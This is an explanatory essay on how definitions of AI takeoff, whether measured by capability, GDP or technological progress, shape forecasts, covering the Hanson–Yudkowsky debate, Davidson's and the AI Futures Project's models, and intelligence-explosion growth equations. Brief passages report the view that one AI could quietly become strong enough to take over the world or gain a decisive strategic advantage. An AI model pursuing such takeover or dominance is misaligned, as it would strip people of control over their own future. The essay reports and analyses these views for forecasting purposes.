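# Definitions of AI takeoff and how they change forecasts of power and economic transformation

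## What "takeoff" means and why forecasts of it conflict

AI takeoff is the transition from one level of AI ability or impact to a much higher one. In the best-known version, AI begins roughly as capable as a person and ends far more capable than anyone. Economists tend to mean the transition from AI that barely affects measured economic growth to AI that drives it. People have argued for almost two decades over whether takeoff will be fast or slow, but they often mean different transitions, so some who disagree about its speed expect much the same future.

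In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published in September 2026, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they call growth above 10 percent a year "extremely unlikely" within the next 10 to 15 years. They think the forces that produce GDP growth will not keep pace with the technology, and they suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They were responding to much higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has talked of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade could bring 30 percent or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100 percent a year.

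The gap between these forecasts is easier to see in the size of the economy than in annual growth rates. An economy growing at 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent it grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30, and at Aschenbrenner's 30 percent it would grow about fiftyfold in 15. The two camps therefore expect very different economies in 2041, but they may hardly differ on what AI systems will be able to do by then. Moll and Imas would count as believers in takeoff if it is measured by AI ability, but as sceptics if it is measured by GDP.

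Some of the gap comes from different assumptions about the technology. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the economy to 2030 under three assumptions about AI's progress. In the "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme scenario produces double-digit growth, but this won't reassure readers who think that scenario is likely.

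### Timelines, takeoff and diffusion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight. One compares AI with a typical worker, another compares it with the best experts in virtually every field, and a third counts only AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across virtually all cognitive tasks.

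A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone such as AGI. Takeoff concerns how quickly change proceeds from a given starting level, and it can vary independently of the timeline. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence thirty years later has a short timeline and a slow takeoff. A long timeline can also go with a fast takeoff, for example if AGI arrives in 2050 and superintelligence follows the next month.

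Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability into firms, governments and daily use. It can lag far behind research. A laboratory may double the ability of its models while most hospitals are still drafting their purchasing rules. Moll and Imas's position is hard to make sense of until one distinguishes diffusion from research progress.

### The parts of a definition

A definition of takeoff needs a quantity to measure, a starting level, a finishing level, a way of measuring time, and an assumed observer who can see the change. Few authors state all five, and changing any of them can reverse the conclusion.

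Moll and Imas differ from their opponents in the quantity they measure, but even people who agree to measure output can be confused by different thresholds. Moll and Imas have bet that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033, while their essay is about growth above 10 percent. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032 alone, they would win the bet even though the result would badly surprise them.

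Forecasts of takeoff also differ because they measure it from different starting points. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert who assumed that AGI will come this century expected it by 2050. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a human professional at the 90th percentile. A company might well hold such a system for months before selling it. A forecaster who measures takeoff from the first working prototype would then record a longer takeoff than one who measures from commercial release, even if both are watching the same company.

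Panellists in the same survey were forecasting the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. That date depends on what outside experts can find out and how quickly they change their minds, so an engineer inside the company would probably date AGI's arrival earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, objected in 2008 to measuring takeoff in calendar time, because a week sounds short only to a human. A group of ordinary two-gigahertz processor cores can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential operations in a week, and Yudkowsky thought a growth forecast stated in those units would shock people less. The objection appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of the blog posts that supplied much of the later vocabulary.

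### From Good to the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

The idea is older than that debate. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 saying that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good (1962) described how this might happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good thought science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than any science had before, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

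Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine far surpassing any person at all intellectual activities could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He gave a quantity (the pace of science) and a starting level, but no finishing level and almost no timescale beyond a remark that fields such as medicine would make giant strides every month. He also did not work out how long each generation of machines would need to design the next, and the speed of the whole process depends on that.

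By 2008 the dispute had shifted to who would do the improving. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, opened the exchange with Yudkowsky by imagining UberTool, a firm that would use its tools to improve those same tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson compared UberTool with the nearest thing to a real attempt, the work of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a team devoted to doing so and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

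Yudkowsky expected something closer to UberTool's success. In Hanson's summary of the view, a single AI could go within a few weeks, largely on its own, from being weak and invisible to outsiders to being strong enough to take over the world. Participants called this runaway self-improvement "foom".

Hanson wrote in December 2008 that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether the gains accumulate inside one project or spread across many. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modules that developers can share or copy. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, the whole AI sector may grow very quickly while no single project gets far ahead. For one project to do so, it would need many deep insights into architecture in quick succession. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each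 doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, and he considered even that nowhere near enough.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was treating minds as black boxes, much like people but cheaper to make. He argued that a designer can enlarge a brain, speed it up or reorganise it, and that none of these is the same as adding more brains. Four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human, though a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size. Hanson thought this argument relied on abstractions that nobody had tested against experience. Yudkowsky replied that economists' experience was entirely with humans. Neither had a working system as evidence, so they argued over whether economic history or the evolution of the brain was the better precedent, without settling it.

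Hanson forecast a faster transition than later accounts often suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, for instance, describes Hanson as expecting "a gradual affair" and Yudkowsky a lightning-fast one. "Gradual" fits how Hanson thought inventions accumulate but is misleading about speed. In the same December 2008 post, he wrote that historical trends suggested watching within the next century for a transition, lasting several years, to a global growth rate 100 to 1,000 times faster. In a comment, he guessed that the new doubling time would be a week to a month. These figures roughly agree. If the world economy now doubles every fifteen years, a hundredfold speed-up would cut that to about eight weeks and a thousandfold one to five or six days. An economy that doubled every month would be about four thousand times larger after a year, compared with twice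 as large under Douglas's yearly doublings.

A later statement by Hanson, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, is a little milder. It describes a transition lasting about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. Doubling in fifteen years means growing 4.7 percent a year, which Moll and Imas would call massive for an advanced economy, so the significance of a growth forecast depends on whose output it covers. Hanson consistently rejected the idea that one project would outrun everyone else.

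Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not zoom ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not zoom ahead of humans. Hanson replied that AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily get rid of humans while preserving those institutions. Growth rates could not confirm this reply because it is a claim about law and power.

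### The axes along which definitions differ

Speed and locality, then, are separate questions. Definitions also differ over the shape of the curve, the number of winners and the thing measured.

Some positions on locality fall between Yudkowsky's single project and Hanson's whole economy. Eric Drexler, who expects AI to come as a collection of specialised services, treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the entire world works to improve a system. At the other, a system improves only itself, and outsiders add very little.

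Most people take "takeoff" to refer to speed, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classes of takeoff speed range from minutes to centuries. Speed is easy to confuse with shape. A takeoff is continuous if progress stays close to what a careful observer would have extrapolated from the past, and discontinuous if it jumps well ahead of that, so a continuous takeoff can still be extremely fast. The extrapolation depends on how much of the past the observer considers. Somebody in 1800 who looked only at the previous century would have failed to foresee the industrial revolution, while somebody who saw history as a series of ever faster growth modes might have been less surprised. When takeoff is measured by GDP, a simple continuation of exponential growth doesn't count as one, even if somebody builds a superintelligent machine.

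The locality of a takeoff does not determine how many winners there are at the end. In his 1962 essay, Good suggested that if America and Russia each built one of his machines, the two machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, which he thought a possible route to world government. A government could also force the leading company to share what it had built, leaving more than one winner. If several systems remain, the outcome depends greatly on whether they compete for resources or share the gains. Bostrom calls the extreme case of one winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

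Paul Christiano measures takeoff by the time world output takes to double. Tobias Baumann has proposed tracking the share of economic activity attributable to autonomous AI systems, partly to avoid having to say when AI reaches "human level", since AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others. But if competition makes AI very cheap, spending on it could fall while it does more of the work, so a share based on spending could understate AI's role.

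### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues offer a simpler way to sort forecasts, by which of three stages the forecaster is trying to date. (Language models drafted most of their text, under human direction and review, but the scheme's merit depends on its logic.) The first stage, capability, begins when a system can first do the task in question, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

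Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. But anyone who accepts both forecasts has to explain why at least fifteen years would pass between the first AGI and its major effects on labour.

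It has some historical support. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also give reasons to doubt the analogy. Software reaches users over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts users, and with electricity the long delay came after the first factories had adopted it.

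The gap between stages can also appear within one person's forecasts. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a forecaster called Matthew is only 70 or 80 percent sure that a system as good as humans at everything and affordable to run would push growth above 30 percent a year. That doubt alone makes his date for such growth later than his date for the capability. If such growth requires the capability, the capability has to be 63 to 71 percent likely by a given year for the growth to be as likely as not by then, even before allowing time for diffusion. Matthew's median for 30 percent growth is about twenty years away or slightly more.

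Sorting forecasts by stage does not resolve every disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) the same question, how likely the global economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median expert said 25 percent and the median superforecaster 5 percent. After the two groups had read each other's arguments, with rewards for predicting what the other side would say, the experts' median was still 25 percent and the superforecasters' had dropped to 2.5 percent.

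## Technological definitions: the time between two levels of AI ability

The classic definition of takeoff, used in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, regardless of what happens to the economy. Bostrom sorted the possibilities into three classes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the book, lists them as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A three-week takeoff falls between two of the classes, but this hardly matters because their main use is to show what people could do in response. Governments could not negotiate a treaty during a takeoff that lasted an afternoon, but over several decades they could sign one and replace it if it were broken.

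The two ends of the interval are harder to define. Bostrom's curve continues past the point where a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation, towards "strong superintelligence", so the interval has more than one possible endpoint. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" terms. She thinks it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without saying what it should be able to achieve in the world.

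Other writing from 2026 supports her point. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030, by which he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines AGI in almost the same words, so the same system would mark the end of takeoff under Patel's definition and the start under theirs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), at one point applies "superintelligence" even to AI that can fully automate AI research and might do little else.

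### Milestones worded as a company's choice

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. The tests below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025), and each describes what the AI could do if it were dropped into the present day. "Compute" means computing power, and "research taste" means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

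| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Resources allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Match, on its own, the productivity of a company's human coders working without AI | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the best one, and also qualify as an Automated Coder | 1% of the company's compute for research taste, 5% for coding |
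| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, though not all at once | A large technology company's resources and three months' preparation; any tenth of the jobs may use at most half of US AI compute |
| Superintelligence | Automate 95% of those jobs while exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | A large technology company's resources and three months' preparation |

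"Twice the gap" is a much stricter requirement than it sounds. The group applies this rule to a superintelligent AI researcher, a milestone it places after SAR. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. In a normal distribution, about one person in nine quintillion would be that good. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the group suggests imagining a sample drawn from parallel Earths.

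In 2026 the group restated the first two milestones as choices a company would make. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say SAR arrives roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI and superintelligence keep their tests based on jobs, presumably because no single employer chooses between people and AI for the whole economy.

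Defining a level of AI ability by a company's choice between its staff and its AI avoids having to set separate thresholds for speed and number of copies. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* described a superhuman coder as AI that could do the best human coder's job, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Applying that description requires deciding how much faster and how many copies. The group chose a thirtyfold speed-up and thirty copies of each coder, but it is hard to justify thirty over twenty or fifty. A company choosing between its staff and its AI weighs speed, price and quality together, and can accept AI that is clumsy at part of the job if it is good enough at the rest.

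A benchmark score would be easier to check, but nobody knows which score to use. The usual candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one because a new model had impressed him, although the milestone itself had not changed. By August Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo puts the Automated Coder threshold at an uplift of about 20, and the group's full model has a median of 32.

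The evaluation organisation METR had criticised the same weakness in February. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) states that a single assumption, about how fast time horizons accelerate, could move the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The choice is hypothetical, because a real company can keep both its engineers and its AI. It probably will for as long as the engineers catch mistakes that the AI misses. A company could prefer AI alone to people alone even if people still had something to add, although the AI Futures Project describes SAR as making human researchers obsolete. The preference also depends on wages, the price of compute and which company is choosing. An outsider would struggle to learn when the preference had changed, since the company need not act on it.

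### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100 percent. His takeoff therefore ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Davidson guessed that AI would go from there to superintelligence in less than a year, but he thought the larger disagreement was about the approach to human level, when AI might already be having a huge effect.

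Tasks count in proportion to what people earned by doing them in 2020. A task that took up 1 percent of paid time but earned 3 percent of the pay would count for 3 percent. Davidson called 20 percent a fairly arbitrary starting point, but 5 percent might reflect only a few isolated successes such as automated driving, and by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. He estimated that automating 20 percent would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since people earned roughly half of the world's $100 trillion output.

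The phrase "could readily automate" covers what AI is able to do, whether or not organisations have adopted it. AI can readily perform a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their software and working habits, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. For example, if an AI reads medical scans as well as a radiologist, the task counts even if no hospital has bought the AI, provided that hospitals could profitably put it to use within the year. The task doesn't count if hospitals would first need five years to rebuild their records.

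Automating a task also requires running enough copies of an AI that can do it. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a hypothetical example in which people write a billion emails a day. To automate that task, AI systems would have to write more than a billion emails of similar quality each day. An AI able to do half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost nothing if the world had only enough chips to run one copy.

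To turn the definition into a number of years, Davidson asked how much harder it is to train the second AI than the first. He measured this in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the software. If newer software gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, each operation counts ten times as much. He guessed that the second AI would need 10,000 times the effective compute of the first, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. Developers could cross a 10,000-fold gap with algorithms ten times better, chips that do ten times more per dollar, and a hundred times the spending.

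Davidson's first calculation left out any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, and at that rate crossing the gap would take eight years. A fuller model of investment and its bottlenecks raised the estimate to twelve years. Including the ways partly capable AI could speed up research and the economy cut it to five. Davidson then ran many simulations with different assumptions and got a median of about three years, with a tenth of the results at 0.8 years or less and a tenth at 12.5 years or more.

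Nobody can observe the percentage directly. Davidson inferred that AI in 2023 could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, because estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion. This method estimates ability from adoption, so its results will be too low if companies are slow to buy AI they could profitably use. The 2020 weights will also become outdated as people take up new kinds of work.

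The forecasts have become outdated faster than the definition. With Davidson's chosen settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for this moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. Both models estimated the compute AGI would need by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Project replaced this comparison with extrapolation from time horizons, and later from uplift and revenue as well.

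Later work has also changed the starting point. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts with AI that fully automates AI research and development, and examines whether software improvements alone could then make AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware. This starting point doesn't depend on how much AI has automated other work, such as accountancy or law.

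### Years of progress in a year

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by how much faster physical technology improves. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robots and spacecraft over roughly the last twenty years. If AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, her measure would be the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that the fields then made in each calendar year. A value of 1 means the pace has not changed. If technology went within two years from what people would otherwise have had in 2100 to what they would have had in 2200, the value would be 50.

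On the fast view, AI that has taken over its own research improves at an accelerating rate and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly advances during this time, so Cotra's curve stays low. The curve then rises steeply as the AI takes months, weeks or even days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

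On the slow view, AI still speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines have also taken over the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. Because that work has to change first, the curve starts to rise before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking, and rises less steeply. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

Cotra suspects that most people who don't worry much about AI catastrophes expect no takeoff at all. Research might speed up modestly, or AI might keep it from slowing down. In the second case, the measured speedup would stay at one even if AI contributed enormously to research, because the measure compares progress with its past pace, not with what would have happened without AI.

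The fast curve also shows how much Cotra's measure can differ from Bostrom's. His takeoff could be over, with superintelligence running in a data centre, while her measure was still about one, so she would record the start of takeoff when he recorded its end. Her measure is more useful to anyone who cares about consequences, such as whether a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons. But it would be a poor warning for anyone hoping to act before the technology appears.

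Progress is also somewhat hard to average across technologies. Batteries might make thirty years of progress in one year, while spacecraft, which need long physical tests, make only three. And "a century of progress" has no settled meaning for an invention that people might never have made.

### Uneven ability

All of these measures are harder to apply when AI is superhuman at one thing and poor at another. In one hypothetical history, AI surpasses the best mathematicians in 2026, the best programmers in 2028, most office workers in 2031 and people in every remaining field in 2034, then becomes superintelligent in 2035. The takeoff lasts nine years if "human-level" means better than people at something very hard, four if it means better than most office workers, and one if it means better than people in every field. If AI had instead surpassed people in the last field only a week before superintelligence,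 the takeoff would be fast in Bostrom's sense under the strictest definition and moderate under the loosest.

Davidson weights abilities by wages, which sometimes gives odd results. An AI that could prove any provable theorem would cover only a tiny share of what people earned in 2020, because few people earn their living by proving theorems. That ability could still matter a great deal if it carried over to AI research, where Davidson expected automation to be easier than elsewhere. In his simulations, the median time from 20 to 100 percent was 4.3 years when he counted only tasks in software and hardware research, against 2.9 years for the whole economy. Automation began earlier in research, so by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it could often already do most of the research.

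An AI with somewhat uneven abilities can still meet the Automated Coder test, since it can make up in volume for what it does badly, as long as it completes every essential task. TED-AI is stricter because the AI has to do nearly every remote job in full, and exceptional skill at one job doesn't compensate for weakness at another. The AI Futures Project also tracks coding and research taste separately, so its model can represent an AI that programs superbly but has mediocre ideas about which experiments to run. METR combines the two skills into one, which is why it regards its own model as forecasting timelines up to an Automated Coder or SAR, and not takeoff, which it counts from SAR onwards.

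Even within coding, AI might become able to do most tasks well before a long tail of awkward ones, or it might become able to do all of them at about the same level of general ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a setting for this. With a long tail, AI would greatly speed up engineers' work long before a company would consider doing without them.

People disagree about whether the unevenness will last. Patel concluded from AI's progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, that AI research would follow soon and every other field not long after. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, expects the unevenness to persist. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. He thinks this will make experiments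 far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If Lambert is right, companies could reach the Automated Coder milestone but never reach superintelligence by that route, in which case a takeoff measured between the two would never be complete.

### Mild definitions of AGI

Two forecasters who expect the same events can report different takeoff lengths if they define AGI differently. Suppose both expect a capable but patchy office assistant in 2027, TED-AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. One calls the assistant AGI, and so reports a one-year timeline to AGI and a four-year takeoff from there to superintelligence. The other reserves the term for TED-AI, and so reports a four-year timeline and a one-year takeoff.

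Cotra believes this happens often. She thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version in mind, which makes the gap they expect between AGI and radical superintelligence look longer than it is. She mentions one estimate that put AGI's arrival two months in the past. The remedy is to ask both people about a later milestone that neither has watered down, such as TED-AI. Cotra doesn't expect this to remove the disagreement entirely, because she suspects that many people with short timelines really do think AI will take a long time to transform the physical world.

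### Speed and continuity

Davidson assumed that AI ability improves continuously with research effort, yet a tenth of his simulations went from 20 to 100 percent in under ten months. The AI Futures Project describes a more extreme case where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many would fit into two years. This pattern doesn't mathematically require a sudden jump, though real systems would reach limits before completing infinitely many doublings.

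A jump in AI progress can be small. If a laboratory discovers a trick overnight that is worth two years of ordinary progress, then returns to its old pace, forecasts extrapolated from past progress will be off by two years. Superintelligence that was thirty years away will now be twenty-eight years away, and the takeoff may be as slow as before by Bostrom's classes.

Davidson's model couldn't represent some kinds of sudden progress around AGI, and it left out delays in training and deploying new systems. He adjusted his estimates by eye to allow for both. His 10th percentile for takeoff time fell from 0.8 to 0.3 years, and his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 to 20 years.

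Sudden jumps in AI ability sometimes go with a slower takeoff. A better training method does nothing for users until a developer has trained a model with it, so the best model can improve in jumps even while researchers' knowledge grows steadily. When Lifland and colleagues added the need to train new AI models to their forecasting model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecasts.

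A milestone can make steady progress look like a jump. A company might switch within a week from preferring its engineers to preferring its AI, even if the AI had improved a little every month for years. Mowshowitz similarly says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has no single starting moment, though he still finds it useful to talk about the point at which it has clearly begun.

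## Whether AI that does AI research speeds up AI progress

Most forecasts of a very fast takeoff rely on a feedback loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more research. This loop is why many forecasters expect only a short gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and superintelligence. But progress can slow down even while AI gets better at research, because each improvement uses up an idea and the next one is usually harder to find. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It happens only if AI's research ability grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

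### The feedback condition

Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from each chip, and let R be research effort. A standard model from growth economics then gives:

growth rate of S = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>−β</sup>

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.6, it raises the growth rate by only 52 percent, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by 24 percent.

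While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the work that software gets from each chip also doubles the amount of research. R then rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate of S becomes c × S<sup>λ−β</sup>. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is more than 1.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. If the values are swapped, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

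| λ | β | r | Time taken by the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a gain of about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Even the accelerating case takes almost six years to reach a thousandfold gain. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, the same gain would take about six months. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but the length of a takeoff also depends on how fast progress was when AI took over the research.

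Forecasters can try to estimate r from history. When software improves at a steady rate, r is the number of times its quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If software quality tripled every year while research effort doubled, r would be about 1.6.

AI can also speed up research greatly without causing an explosion. Suppose AI takes over the research in the slowing case, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, and immediately supplies ten times the effort that people did. The growth rate jumps about 2.5-fold, then falls, returning to its old level once software is a hundred times better. When software is three times better, the growth rate is still twice what it was before AI took over, even though it is already falling.

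Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same condition and points out that S measures efficiency. The equation therefore describes a "labour explosion", in which the same chips do more and more work of the same kind. Ord treats this as a rough lower bound, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent.

In the table's first case, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 7.7 years. Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field expects this, and shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. For example, if software improved at a rate proportional to S × log S, it would eventually outgrow every exponential but remain finite at every date. An observer could not tell from a few years of accelerating progress which kind of growth was under way.

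### Experiments, retraining and the tasks left to people

The simple equation assumes that research needs only thinking, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose research effort, R, is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments, and a fixed stock of chips limits the experiments. Doubling the thinking then raises R by only 41 percent, which has the same effect as halving λ. In the case where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate becomes c × S<sup>0.3−0.4</sup>, so each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last and there is no explosion. The explosion would return if each doubling of software quality also halved the computing an experiment needs, because the same chips could then run twice as many experiments. That may hold for small tests, but an experiment on the newest and largest models could need as much computing as ever.

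The objection is stronger if thinking can replace experiments only up to a point. Economists often represent this as R = (½T<sup>ρ</sup> + ½E<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where R is research effort, T is thinking, E is experiments and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative and E is fixed, R has a ceiling however much thinking AI supplies. If T and E both start at 1 and only T grows, the ceiling is 4 when ρ is −0.5 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. AI could therefore produce a large one-off speed-up without causing an explosion.

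Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to such an explosion, but argues that thinking probably substitutes for computing power more easily in AI research than economic estimates suggest. Researchers with far more time to think would plausibly choose more informative experiments and abandon bad ones sooner. It is unclear how far thinking could replace computing power, because no laboratory has had nearly unlimited thinking and a fixed number of chips.

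Training each new model also takes time. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time, and shows that progress can become infinite by a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Gains can still be enormous if the generation time stays fixed. If each generation took three months and the first four improved software by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, the total gain after a year would be almost 33,000-fold. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

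Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research as a single quantity of labour. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

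Neither capability nor efficiency is enough by itself. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how poorly one research task substitutes for another, an AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited computing power, because people would still have to do the other half. If it could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. A capable but inefficient AI is limited by the number of chips available. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 3,000 more could get at most 4,000 researchers' worth of output, no matter how many tasks its AI learned to do.

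An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency return plays the same role as r, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which covers outcomes from clearly no explosion to rapid acceleration. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and adding it would probably lower that figure.

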